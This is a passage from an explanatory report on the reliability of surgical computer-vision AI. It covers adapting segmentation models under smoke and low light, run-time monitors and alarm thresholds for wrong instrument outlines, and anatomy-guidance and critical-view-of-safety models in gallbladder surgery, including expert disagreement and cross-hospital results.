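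This was a small test outside the operating room, and the clinicians judged how the tissue looked without a smoke-free reference to check for false detail. Live use would also add delay, because the network needs two later frames before it can restore the current one. At its speed of 16 frames a second, that is a wait of 125 milliseconds, plus processing time.

### Adapting the model during the operation

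Test-time adaptation adjusts the model while it runs, rather than changing the image. Nobody can draw correct masks during an operation, so the model has to learn from its own output. Jiang and colleagues tested a method that limits when the model learns and what it can change.

For each frame, the model gives every pixel a probability of belonging to an instrument. The software converts each probability to entropy, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the model becomes more certain either way. It averages the entropy of the most uncertain fifth of the pixels and updates the model only if the average exceeds 0.08. This threshold is low, since even a pixel with a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08, and the software updated the model on 81% of frames.

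The temporal constraint uses the previous frame's mask as a reference. The software estimates how the picture has moved, shifts the old mask to match, and compares it with the new one wherever the model's confidence in both is high. It then makes one small adjustment to the model that lowers the entropy and brings the two masks closer. This adjustment can alter only 0.77% of the model's parameters, and the software restores the original model at the start of each new video.

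Lowering entropy is risky because it rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the model gives part of an instrument's shaft a 0.3 probability of being instrument, so it wrongly labels the shaft as tissue. An update that lowers the probability to 0.1 cuts the entropy from 0.88 to 0.47, which counts as an improvement. Once the model is confidently wrong in two successive frames, the temporal constraint treats the error as reliable and helps preserve it. The confidence score would then rise while the error went undetected.

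Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on five videos that they had not used to select the model. These are the average Dice scores at the severe level:

| Disturbance | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.816 | 0.796 |
| Blur | 0.826 | 0.819 |
| Low light | 0.325 | 0.808 |
| Smoke | 0.830 | 0.800 |

Adaptation improved the model's performance in the dark but worsened it under the other three disturbances. The original model did better in ten of the twelve combinations of disturbance and severity. In one smoky frame from the main test, adaptation lowered the score from about 0.82 to 0.29.

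Most of the improvement came from recalculating stored averages, not from learning. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which use averages stored from training to rescale the numbers passing through them. Those averages no longer fit very dark video. In the main test on all 901 frames, recalculating them from the current video raised the overall score from 0.853 to 0.886, and the full method reached only 0.888. Recalculation took 11 milliseconds a frame, while the full method took 71, too slow for video at 25 frames a second. Jiang and colleagues also compared versions with and without the temporal constraint, updating both on the same frames, and found that the constraint added essentially nothing to the score.

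Recalculating the averages also accounts for most of the drop in score in smoke, where the stored averages still worked. The model showed the clearest sign of learning from its own mistakes when the researchers kept the stored averages and let it learn only from its output. It then averaged 0.847, worse than with no adaptation, mainly because it failed in severe darkness. Uncertainty was a poor guide to when an update would help, since it rose in both smoke and darkness. A safer system might therefore need to test whether an update has helped and, if not, go back to the original model or withhold its output.

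### Cleaning the lens and suspending the output

Wiping the lens, turning up the light, or pausing cautery until the smoke clears can recover real information, which no restoration software can do. Each interrupts the surgeon for a moment but gives both the surgeon and the software a clearer image.

Suction can remove smoke through the instrument's tip or a port in the abdomen. But it doesn't prevent every brief loss of view, and it can affect the gas pressure that holds the abdomen open. Lu and colleagues note that systems that regulate gas flow without a valve in the port can draw room air into the abdomen during suction.

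If the picture stays poor, the software can hide its output and display the reason, much as it can remove a marker after losing its target. The quality limit for doing this should come from tests of the particular model, because people can't reliably judge how badly a model will do from how bad the picture looks. If a task needed a Dice score of at least 0.85, the original model in Jiang's main test could keep running in all three levels of simulated smoke but would have to stop in severe darkness. The software should also check the area around the instrument's tip separately, since a small drop of blood there may hardly change the frame's average quality. With a smoke map like the one Lu and colleagues' network produces, the software could hide only the part of an overlay where the smoke is thick.

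The model's uncertainty can supplement these measurements. *Real-time anatomy recognition in laparoscopic liver resection using video segmentation AI model* reports that uncertainty could trigger an alert in over 90% of critical cases, although it correlated only moderately with errors in individual pixels (r = 0.44). Surgeons' tolerance for such alerts would also depend on the false-alarm rate.

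A strict limit on image quality has a drawback, because smoke and blood are most common when a surgeon may want help. When Buck and colleagues asked where smoke removal would be most useful, the most frequent answer was while sealing bleeding vessels. The limit also can't catch a wrong outline in a clear image. Catching that error requires checking the mask itself.

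## A monitor that watches for wrong instrument outlines

A run-time monitor can check the mask itself by measuring things that tend to accompany a bad outline. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) describes one for robotic surgery called TCSR-Monitor, which runs alongside a model that outlines instruments, without changing it. For each frame, the monitor calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. It uses only the camera picture, the model's output and the previous masks, so in principle a hospital could add it to a product whose inner workings are inaccessible.

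Pham and colleagues counted a mask as a failure if its IoU with the expert's mask was below 0.5. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.75, which catches masks that look plausible but leave out part of an instrument or include some of the tissue beside it.

### Simpler warning signals

The signal that takes the least computation is the model's own uncertainty. A program can average the entropy of all the pixels to get one score for the frame, but this score can be misleadingly low when the model misses an instrument altogether. Suppose the model gives every pixel a 0.02 probability of being instrument. Each pixel's entropy is then only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the frame looks safe. A correct mask usually has a rim of uncertain pixels around its edge, which raises the average, so the empty mask can appear safer than the correct one.

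*Beyond Ground Truth* (2026), a study of dental images, found the same problem with confidence scores, which stayed very high when the model produced an almost empty mask. Across 500 test images, higher confidence was weakly correlated with worse outlines (r = −0.14).

Maximum confidence is an even simpler signal because it uses only the probability of the most likely label, but it too can stay high when that label is wrong.

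An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Where their outputs differ, at least one must be wrong. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which tested failure detection on CT and MRI scans, measures disagreement as the share of models whose label differs from the most common one. If three of five models label a pixel as instrument and two label it as tissue, the disagreement is 0.4. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), the overlap between ensemble members' masks was consistently the best failure detector on radiology scans. The drawback during surgery is that every model must process every frame. Models trained on the same images may also make the same mistake.

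Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an image differs from the training data. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, which its last layer turns into labels. The software records the average and spread of these features for each label in the training images, then measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average, relative to the spread. If a feature averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 18 is four standard deviations away. The full calculation, called the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for features that rise and fall together.

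In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 such scores, some based on features and others on the model's confidence. In one test, on gallbladder operations at a single hospital, they trained a model to name the instrument in smoke-free frames, then checked whether each score could pick out smoky ones.

The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen smoky frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank frames the wrong way round. Maximum confidence had an AUROC of 0.32 on the smoky frames. The best method, which combines features with the model's output, reached 0.72.

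The model was also more confident about some instruments that were not in its training data. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled an instrument as a grasper in familiar video, and 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments from a different dataset.

Feature distance is probably the better choice for detecting unfamiliar images, but an unfamiliar image doesn't always produce a wrong mask. A model may outline an instrument well through thin smoke, and it may fail on a frame that looks ordinary.

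### From 22 measurements to one risk score

TCSR-Monitor tries to predict the failure directly. It calculates 22 features of its own, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 7 | Average probability inside the mask, average entropy, share of very uncertain pixels |
| Shape | 6 | Area, number of separate pieces, length of the outline |
| Change over time | 5 | Overlap with the previous mask, distance the mask's centre has jumped |
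| Image quality | 4 | Brightness, sharpness, contrast, share of pixels with glare |

A learning program called XGBoost combines them by building many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Pham and colleagues trained it on frames with known true masks, so it could learn which combinations tend to go with a low IoU. For the undamaged frames, they used masks that the segmentation model had produced for images outside its own training set, because its masks for training images would have been unrealistically good.

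If a mask has broken into three pieces, its centre has jumped across the screen and the picture is blurred, the monitor could give the mask a high risk score even if the segmentation model is confident. Calculating the features takes about half a millisecond per frame, which is negligible compared with the 40 milliseconds between frames at 25 frames per second.

The monitor relies most on confidence features. In one version, they account for 57.9% of the importance that XGBoost assigns to the features, compared with 20.6% for image quality, 16.5% for shape and 5.0% for change over time. Pham and colleagues also trained a monitor on the confidence features alone, and it performed only modestly worse than the one trained on the full set. Much of the advantage over plain entropy therefore seems to come from learning how to combine several confidence measurements.

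### The test on robotic surgery

Pham and colleagues used EndoVis 2017, a public set of ten robotic surgery recordings. They used seven recordings for training and calibration and took 825 test frames from the other three. They digitally damaged each test frame in six ways (two kinds of blur, noise, JPEG compression, and changes to brightness and contrast) at five levels of severity. This produced 24,750 degraded frames, none of which contained artificial smoke or blood.

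In the main robustness test, the monitor was trained on five kinds of damage and tested on the sixth, with each kind left out in turn. Its AUROC was 0.814, which means that, given a random failed frame and a random successful one, it assigned the failed frame the higher risk about four times in five. Entropy scored 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all six kinds raised the monitor's score only to 0.827, which is good evidence that it hadn't just memorised particular kinds of damage.

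| Test | TCSR-Monitor | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged frames, failure below 0.5 | 0.877 | 0.764 |
| Undamaged frames, failure below 0.75 | 0.793 | 0.483 |
| Kind of damage absent from training | 0.814 | 0.481 |
| Damaged frames only, all severities together | 0.946 | 0.594 |
| Damaged frames only, one severity at a time | 0.807 to 0.861 | 0.366 to 0.505 |
| Masks from SAM2, failure below 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.984 |
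| Masks from SAM2, failure below 0.75 | 0.930 | 0.988 |

A monitor could do well on a mixture of clean and damaged frames just by detecting damage, since damaged frames fail more often. Pham and colleagues therefore tested the monitor on damaged frames alone, where it scored 0.946, compared with 0.594 for entropy.

That control is a good idea, but 0.946 probably overstates how well the monitor works. At each of the five severities, it scored between 0.807 and 0.861. The combined score can be higher than all five because severe damage causes more failures than mild damage, so a monitor scores higher if it can tell the two apart. The separate scores are a fairer measure of how well it picks out the wrong masks among equally damaged pictures. By that measure, it still clearly outperforms entropy.

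With SAM2, the monitor, which had learned from another model's mistakes, did worse than plain entropy at both limits. SAM2 had no surgical training in this test and failed on 51.2% of frames at the stricter limit, compared with 6.9% for the original model. Its failures also usually came with high uncertainty, which entropy can detect. A monitor trained on SAM2's own output reached 0.997, so developers should choose and train a monitor for the model it will check.

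Entropy also did better on undamaged video by one measure, the share of alarms that would be real, averaged over possible thresholds. At the 0.5 limit, it scored 0.635 and TCSR-Monitor scored 0.468. TCSR-Monitor ranked failures higher overall, but the frames that entropy ranked as riskiest were more often true failures.

The monitor has not yet been tested successfully on a second surgical dataset. Pham and colleagues tried a dataset of gallbladder operations, but a programming error left nearly all the reference masks empty, so every frame counted as a failure. They reported the error and left the corrected test for later.

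### Three recordings are not 825 patients

Neighbouring frames show the same instruments, tissue and lighting, so a second frame adds little information to the first. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent frames as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per recording and ρ is the correlation between frames within a recording. The 825 test frames average 275 per recording, so even a correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 29 independent frames.

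To account for this, Pham and colleagues recalculated the AUROC 5,000 times, each time using three recordings drawn at random from the three available, with repeats allowed. For undamaged frames at the 0.5 limit, the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.99, so the monitor could be nearly perfect or no better than chance. The interval for entropy, 0.41 to 0.90, overlaps most of that range.

Even this interval is crude, because three recordings allow only ten different combinations. There were also only 14 failures at this limit, and one recording had none. The 24,750 damaged frames add little information because they are altered copies of the same 825 frames.

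In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 surgical AI papers from a leading 2023 conference and found only one that reported confidence intervals. They then calculated intervals in two ways, by treating every frame as independent and by resampling whole videos before resampling frames within them. The second method made the interval for the Dice score 2.3 times wider in an instrument segmentation task and the interval for the main score 13.3 times wider in a surgical action recognition task.

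### Choosing when to raise an alarm

AUROC measures how well a score ranks frames, but an alarm also needs a threshold. Pham and colleagues chose the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses labelled cases to keep a chosen kind of error below a target. They aimed to miss no more than 10% of failures.

Suppose the calibration frames include 50 failures. The software sorts them by risk score and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest, so it misses five of them. If the next failure comes from the same source as those 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It is missed only in the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is 5/51, or 9.8%. This holds even for a poor monitor, but it has to flag far more correct frames to reach the target.

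The guarantee depends on the next failure resembling the old ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and future cases wouldn't change their statistical pattern. Surgical video fits the assumption poorly because frames from one operation resemble each other more than they resemble frames from the next. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that mild violations weaken the guarantee only mildly. But a new hospital or camera may cause a larger violation, and Pham and colleagues don't claim a certified guarantee for their video.

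*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) describes software, tested outside surgery, that highlights the parts of a mask likely to be wrong. With thresholds set on one collection of skin photographs, the software missed more errors in another collection than the targets allowed. Recalibrating with 100 images from the new collection brought missed errors back below the targets on average. A hospital could recalibrate in the same way, but someone would first have to draw the correct masks.

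Even when the overall target holds, it can conceal a bad result for one group of frames. With a single threshold, TCSR-Monitor missed 10.0% of failures overall but 50.5% of those at the mildest severity:

| Severity of damage | Failures missed, single threshold | Failures missed, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
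| 5 (most severe) | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| All | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The overall figure doesn't show this because mild damage causes few of the failures. If 100 of 1,000 failures were in mildly damaged frames, a monitor could miss 50 of those and 50 of the other 900 and still have an overall miss rate of 10%.

Pham and colleagues corrected the imbalance with Mondrian calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each group. This lowered the miss rate at the mildest severity to 9.3%, but raised false alarms there from 12.8% to 58.7% of correct frames. Across all damaged frames, false alarms rose from 17.6% to 34.2%. The mildly damaged frames are the closest to normal surgery, and at 25 frames a second, the monitor would flag about 15 correct ones every second.

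This is probably because failures in nearly clear pictures have lower risk scores, which overlap with those of correct masks. Lowering the threshold to catch these failures also flags correct masks. Separate thresholds can change which pictures the misses occur in, but they can't make the monitor better at distinguishing wrong masks from correct ones.

Pham and colleagues knew how severely each frame was damaged because they had damaged it themselves. In an operating room, software would have to estimate the severity from the picture, and if the estimate were wrong, it would apply the wrong threshold.

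### Ten thousand frames

Rare failures create a further problem, which a simple calculation makes clear. Suppose that 1.7% of frames fail, as in the undamaged test video at the 0.5 limit. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of correct frames. That false-alarm rate is lower than the 17.6% measured across damaged frames with a single threshold. Over 10,000 frames, which is under seven minutes of video, the result would be:

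| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mask | 153 | 17 | 170 |
| Correct mask | 983 | 8,847 | 9,830 |
| Total | 1,136 | 8,864 | 10,000 |

Only 13% of the alarms are real, so the surgeon gets more than six false alarms for each true one, even though the monitor catches 90% of failures and falsely flags only 10% of correct frames. This happens because correct frames far outnumber failures. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1.6% of correct frames while still catching 90% of failures.

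### Comparing two models' outlines

*Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (Gupta and Singla, 2026) describes a different monitor, in which a second model outlines the same polyp and software measures how much the two masks overlap. Low overlap suggests that the first mask is wrong.

They trained both models on one public dataset and tested the method on 1,223 images from four others. They counted a Dice score below 0.5, equivalent to an IoU below 0.33, as a failure, so the errors to be detected were worse than those in the TCSR-Monitor tests. The AUROC was 0.960 when the two models had different designs and 0.923 when they differed only in their training runs. It fell to 0.863 when the second model was MedSAM, which needs a box marking the area to outline. The box came from the first model's mask, so an error in that mask could cause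 an error in MedSAM's mask too.

Empty masks made the task easier, because a program can detect them without a second model. The first model produced an empty mask for 177 images that contained a polyp. Leaving these images out reduced the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.876. A method that reruns one model on slightly altered copies of the image did much worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.905 to 0.621.

In a real colonoscopy, most frames show no polyp, so an empty mask is usually correct. Gupta and Singla's rule gives two empty masks an overlap of zero, so it would raise false alarms on healthy bowel. Counting two empty masks as agreement would prevent those alarms, but then no alarm would be raised when both models missed a polyp. The method is therefore better suited to checking a polyp's outline than to checking whether a polyp is present.

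The share of alarms that are correct again depends on how common failures are. At the threshold Gupta and Singla chose, 76% of alarms were correct in a test set where 19% of masks were failures. If the detection and false-alarm rates had been the same but 1.7% of masks had failed, about 19% of alarms would have been correct.

Two models can also agree on the same mistake. In one image, the two models' masks matched each other with a Dice score of 0.793, but the first model's mask matched the true outline with a score of 0.467. Their shared training data may make shared mistakes more likely. Difficult images can also affect both a checking program and the model it checks. Yang and colleagues found that blur and weak edges often caused their program for detecting covered tools to misname them.

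### From flagged frames to a useful warning

Pham and colleagues consider their frame-by-frame alarms too frequent for clinical use unless software groups them into events or suppresses some of them. One possible rule would alert the surgeon only if at least four of the last five frames raise an alarm. With the rates in the 10,000-frame example, and if every frame were independent, five correct frames would trigger an alert about 0.05% of the time, and five failed frames would trigger one 92% of the time. The rule would delay the alert until at least the end of the fourth frame, 0.16 seconds after the failure starts.

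Real frames aren't independent, so the benefit would be smaller. A patch of glare that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. If the 983 false alarms came in 20 runs of about two seconds each, the rule would remove almost none of them. The surgeon would see three false warnings a minute, which is better than hundreds of flashes but still hard to tolerate. To find out how well grouping works, researchers need to measure how long false alarms last and count them per operation as well as per frame.

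The right response to an alarm depends on how the mask is used. If the outline only colours an instrument that the surgeon can already see, the software can hide it with little loss and display the reason, as it can when smoke spoils the picture. To prevent flicker, it should restore the outline only after the risk has stayed low for a second or so. A loud sound would be hard to justify at these false-alarm rates.

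Other software may use the same mask, for example to estimate the distance between an instrument and a blood vessel. That software needs to receive the alarm too, or it will keep calculating from the bad mask after the outline has disappeared from the screen.

A robot that acts on its own needs a stronger response. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a research version of the da Vinci robot requests human help when the predictions of the models in an ensemble differ too much. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses a similar signal in simulation to return control to the surgeon. It also limits the robot's movements to a defined safe region, even when the monitor misses a failure.

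An outline display has no equivalent protection against a missed failure. In the 10,000-frame example, 17 wrong masks would stay on the screen with no alarm. A green border or a "checked" tick would make those masks look more trustworthy than they would without a monitor, so the display should leave outlines unmarked when there is no alarm.

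## Anatomy guidance during gallbladder removal

Run-time monitors learn to detect wrong outlines from frames in which a person has drawn the correct one. In gallbladder surgery, the correct outline can be uncertain because the most important structures look alike, and experienced surgeons disagree about what even a clear image shows.

### Cutting the wrong duct

The gallbladder stores bile and empties through the cystic duct into the common bile duct, which carries bile to the bowel. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the small artery beside it. Surgeons fear mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cutting the wrong one. Bile may then leak into the abdomen, and the patient can face sepsis, a scarred and narrowed duct, repeated procedures and sometimes death.

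*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review by Cosma and colleagues, reports that major bile duct injuries occur in 0.15% to 0.36% of keyhole gallbladder removals. The range rises to 0.4% to 1.5% when milder injuries and bile leaks are included.

In a 2003 study described by Mascagni and colleagues, Way and colleagues examined 252 bile duct injuries and traced 97% to a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Failures of technical skill accounted for the other 3%.

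Strasberg and colleagues had described a safeguard in 1995, the critical view of safety. It has three criteria, and the surgeon should meet all of them before clipping anything:

- The hepatocystic triangle, which lies between the cystic duct, the main duct from the liver and the liver's lower surface, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

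The common bile duct does not enter the gallbladder, so a surgeon who can see where each structure ends is unlikely to cut that duct by mistake. Guidelines recommend getting this view, called the critical view of safety, in every gallbladder removal. But in video audits that Mascagni and colleagues cite, surgeons correctly achieved it in only 9% to 16% of operations.

Difficult anatomy probably doesn't explain most of that gap. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that surgeons can achieve the critical view in 90% to 95% of cases, and mentions subjective judgement and overconfidence as reasons for the shortfall. It also cites Way's analysis for the claim that the view prevents over 97% of major injuries when surgeons apply it properly. That claim seems too strong, because Way's 97%, as Mascagni and colleagues describe it, is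 the share of injuries that began with a misperception, not the share that the critical view would have prevented.

### Colouring zones and judging the view

GoNoGoNet, an early guidance model, colours tissue by risk. According to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a narrative review, Madani and colleagues built it using ten frames from each of 290 videos from American and European hospitals. Three surgeons marked the safe and dangerous areas in every frame, and a fourth reviewed their markings. The "Go" zone lies in the triangle close to the gallbladder's lower border, and the "No-Go" zone lies deeper, towards the main ducts and the vessels of the liver. In the original tests, the model's Dice score was 0.70 for the Go zone and 0.83 for the No-Go zone.

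DeepCVS (2022), which judges whether a frame meets each of the three criteria, had a mean average precision of 71.9%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks frames that meet a criterion above those that don't. Random guessing would score roughly the share of frames that meet the criterion. Successors such as LG-CVS, which represents the outlined structures and their positions as a graph, scored up to 67.3%, but on a different dataset, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

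GoNoGoNet can mislabel dangerous tissue as safe while the surgeon is still dissecting, and DeepCVS can wrongly classify the critical view of safety as achieved moments before the surgeon applies the clip.

### High overlap, wrong duct

In a hypothetical frame, the true No-Go zone covers 200,000 pixels and the Go zone beside it covers 60,000. A stretch of common bile duct, 150 pixels long and 40 wide, lies inside the No-Go zone along the border between them. One map is correct except that it colours these 6,000 duct pixels as Go. Another leaves 40,000 pixels of the No-Go zone uncoloured, all far from the duct.

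| | Map wrong only at the duct | Map wrong only far from the duct |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, No-Go zone | 194,000 / 200,000 = 0.97 | 160,000 / 200,000 = 0.80 |
| IoU, Go zone | 60,000 / 66,000 = 0.91 | 60,000 / 60,000 = 1.00 |
| Mean IoU | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Share of the duct marked No-Go | 0% | 100% |

The map with the higher score could lead the surgeon to cut the duct. Developers could reveal this problem by reporting the share of duct pixels that the model marks as dangerous, separately from the average.

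GoNoGoNet's developers also ran it on videos of 11 operations that ended in a bile duct injury and 11 that did not. Surgeons in the injury videos touched tissue outside the Go zone more often, which suggests that the zones are related to the risk of injury. But the contacts that caused the injuries were in the No-Go zone, unclassified tissue and the Go zone, so the map would have coloured at least some of them as safe.

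### Clear pictures of unfamiliar anatomy

Software can measure smoke or detect that a grasper has covered the duct. But inflammation and scarring can distort the tissue until the familiar landmarks are hard to recognise, even in a sharp, well-lit image that passes every quality check. A model trained on easy operations may still confidently label whatever looks most like a cystic duct.

Such anatomy is scarce in the training data, partly because developers leave it out. Cosma and colleagues describe an early landmark detector whose developers excluded bleeding and pronounced scarring. The SAGES organisers excluded "bailout" operations, in which the surgeon found conditions unsafe and changed plan, for example by switching to open surgery or removing only part of the gallbladder. This is reasonable for a contest about the moments before the surgeon applies a clip, but the scores therefore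 don't cover some of the most dangerous cases. One group, however, trained a model to outline scar tissue, using 21 operations for acute inflammation, and it reached a Dice score of 0.61.

Even in ordinary anatomy, the critical structures are small. In one comparison in Cosma's review, every model's average precision was below 25% for the cystic duct, cystic artery and cystic plate (the tissue between the gallbladder and liver) under a scoring rule that requires close-fitting boxes. *CasCVS-Net* (2026), which describes a newer model, still lists the cystic plate and hepatocystic triangle as hard to locate and outline. Another model outlined the cystic duct and artery with an IoU of 65%, close to the 70% between two human annotators.

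### Three experts and one label

The best figures on expert disagreement come from the SAGES challenge, a contest organised by the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons. It used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the surgeon placed the first clip. Three surgeons from a pool of 20 rated each video, after training on a shared protocol and passing an exam.

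Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, give the number of raters who thought that each video met all three criteria. Adding their training and test counts together gives:

| Raters who passed the video | Videos |
|---|---|
| None | 559 |
| One | 192 |
| Two | 121 |
| All three | 128 |

The three raters disagreed on 313 videos, almost a third of the total. Disagreement was more common among videos that looked adequate, which is where it matters. Of the 249 videos that at least two raters passed, the remaining rater rejected nearly half.

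A model normally trains on one answer per frame, so the organisers merged the ratings by taking the majority for each criterion separately. This can pass a video that most of the panel would reject. If one surgeon accepts all three criteria, another accepts everything except the detached gallbladder, and the third accepts only the detached gallbladder, each criterion gets two votes and the video passes with only one surgeon's full approval. Xiang counted 18 such cases among the 192 videos that only one surgeon fully approved.

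The organisers also made a softer label that reflects how confident the raters were. Each rater gave a confidence c from 0 to 1, and the organisers converted each vote l (1 for yes, 0 for no) to 0.5 + (l − 0.5) × c. For example, two yes votes with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.9 and 0.8, and a no vote with a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.25. The label is the average of these three values, 0.65, whereas a majority vote would have recorded a yes.

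### Results across hospitals and countries

Thirteen teams entered the challenge. The best mean average precision was 69.1%, compared with 59.1% for an existing model that the organisers had retrained.

Alapatt and colleagues judge that the leading systems are approaching expert level. Their evidence is that these systems outscored an imaginary expert who sides with the minority every time the panel splits. This is a low bar, because no real rater loses every vote. Their figures allow a fairer comparison. When three raters split, two of them match the majority, so the average rater's accuracy follows from how often the panel agreed:

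| Criterion | Test frames with a unanimous panel | Average rater's match with the majority | Best accuracy among the top five teams | Best average precision of any team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two structures only | 77% | 92% | 90% | 59% |
| Triangle cleared | 73% | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| Lower third detached | 82% | 94% | 92% | 66% |

By this measure, the models score within about two points of an average rater, who has a small advantage because their own vote helps to form the majority. This gives some support to the claim of near-expert performance, but accuracy overstates how well both models and raters do because most frames fail each criterion. The models' average precision, a stricter measure, was lowest for the two-structures criterion, which bears most directly on cutting the wrong duct.

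The organisers then rescored each entry on ten subsets of the test videos, defined by features such as country, camera maker, whether the surgery was robotic, and how unsure the raters were. They took each team's second-lowest subset result as its score. The winner on this test scored 59.1%, about ten points below its result on the full set.

Other systems have also lost accuracy on operations from outside their development data. When researchers tested GoNoGoNet on such operations, its Dice score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 for the Go zone and from 0.83 to 0.80 for the No-Go zone. It found only 52% of the Go zone, yet it classified 92% of all pixels correctly because most of the picture belongs to neither zone. EndoDigest, which locates the cutting of the cystic duct and saves a clip for later review, produced a usable clip in 91% of 100 test videos but in only 75% of 144 videos from four centres.

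In the most extreme case in Cosma's review, a segmentation model achieved a mean IoU of 0.96 on a public dataset but missed large amounts of anatomy in another group's images. Its developers had split the dataset randomly by image, so near-identical frames from one operation could end up in both the training and test sets. The model could then score well by recognising operations from its training data.

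### Approving a view that experts reject

A surgeon about to apply a clip needs a yes-or-no answer on whether the critical view has been achieved, whereas a contest can rank models without one. Xiang and colleagues built a program that either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. They first set its threshold in the usual way, aiming to confirm, on average, no more than 10% of videos with an inadequate view.

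On the 300 test videos it came close to the target, wrongly confirming 25 of the 238 inadequate videos (10.5%). It made this error more often when one rater had passed the video (8 of 39, or 21%) than when none had (17 of 199, or 9%). With only 39 videos in the first group, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from 9% to 37%, but the result fits the 21% that the team had found in the training videos.

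Disputed videos look more like adequate ones, so when a threshold allows a fixed number of mistakes, they tend to be concentrated in the disputed videos. Better recognition may not help. Suppose 27% of inadequate videos are disputed, as in the training set, and developers hold overall false confirmations at 10%. If an improved model cuts errors on the clear-cut videos from 6% to 3%, and the developers loosen the threshold until the total is back at 10%, errors on disputed videos rise from 21% to 29%.

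Xiang and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised assumptions, but their data support it only weakly. Across 11 models, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, though the uncertainty range just included no relationship. On the test set, the less accurate of two models confirmed more disputed videos.

When the program agrees with one qualified surgeon against two, it may not be wrong. Xiang and colleagues estimate that, for a model about as accurate as theirs, a new panel would reject 57% of the same confirmations. The panel would accept the other 43%, so some of these "errors" are differences of opinion. A surgeon deciding whether to cut would presumably want to know about the disagreement in either case.

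### Studies with surgeons

Recent experiments show that overlays can change surgeons' decisions. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 73 videos to colour an "alert zone" over the ligament that contains the common bile duct. Cosma and colleagues report that the model's overlap (IoU) with outside experts' markings was about 0.70. In a randomised pilot using recorded video, the overlay raised the share of correct decisions about where to cut from 58% to 90%.

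In another offline experiment, anatomy overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers. Reviewers judged 70% of those changes to be safer, so about 19% of all answers improved and about 8% changed without becoming safer. The 8% matters as much as the 19%, because an overlay that leads a surgeon to abandon a correct judgement could cause an injury that would otherwise have been avoided.

Live tests have been small. One model assessed the critical view during 40 planned operations. It agreed with surgeons in 33 of the 34 cases where they judged the view adequate and in all six where they judged it inadequate. Six out of six is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 54% for inadequate views. The surgeons judged the view adequate in 85% of these operations, far above the 9% to 16% in the video audits, which suggests easier cases, a more lenient standard, or both.

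The evidence for coaching after the operation is stronger. Researchers randomised 18 surgeons from ten hospitals in a trial of AI-supported coaching, and the coached surgeons achieved the critical view more often. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (2025) reports a rise from 11% to 78% in a coaching study by Wu and colleagues, apparently the same trial. If the groups were equal, the number of coached surgeons achieving the view rose from one to seven out of nine, which is a large increase but in a very small sample.

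Hospitals have also reported gains in routine use. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (2026) describes an earlier programme of AI video review during which use of the critical view rose from 39.2% to 69.2% in three months. At three hospitals that installed a system called SurgSmart, 15 of 18 surgeons improved their scores for the view. Neither was a controlled comparison, so surgeons may have improved partly because they knew somebody was reviewing their videos.

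All of these studies measured overlap, decisions or technique. Cosma and colleagues found none that showed fewer bile duct injuries. These injuries are so rare that proving a reduction would take a very large trial.

### Attention lost to the overlay

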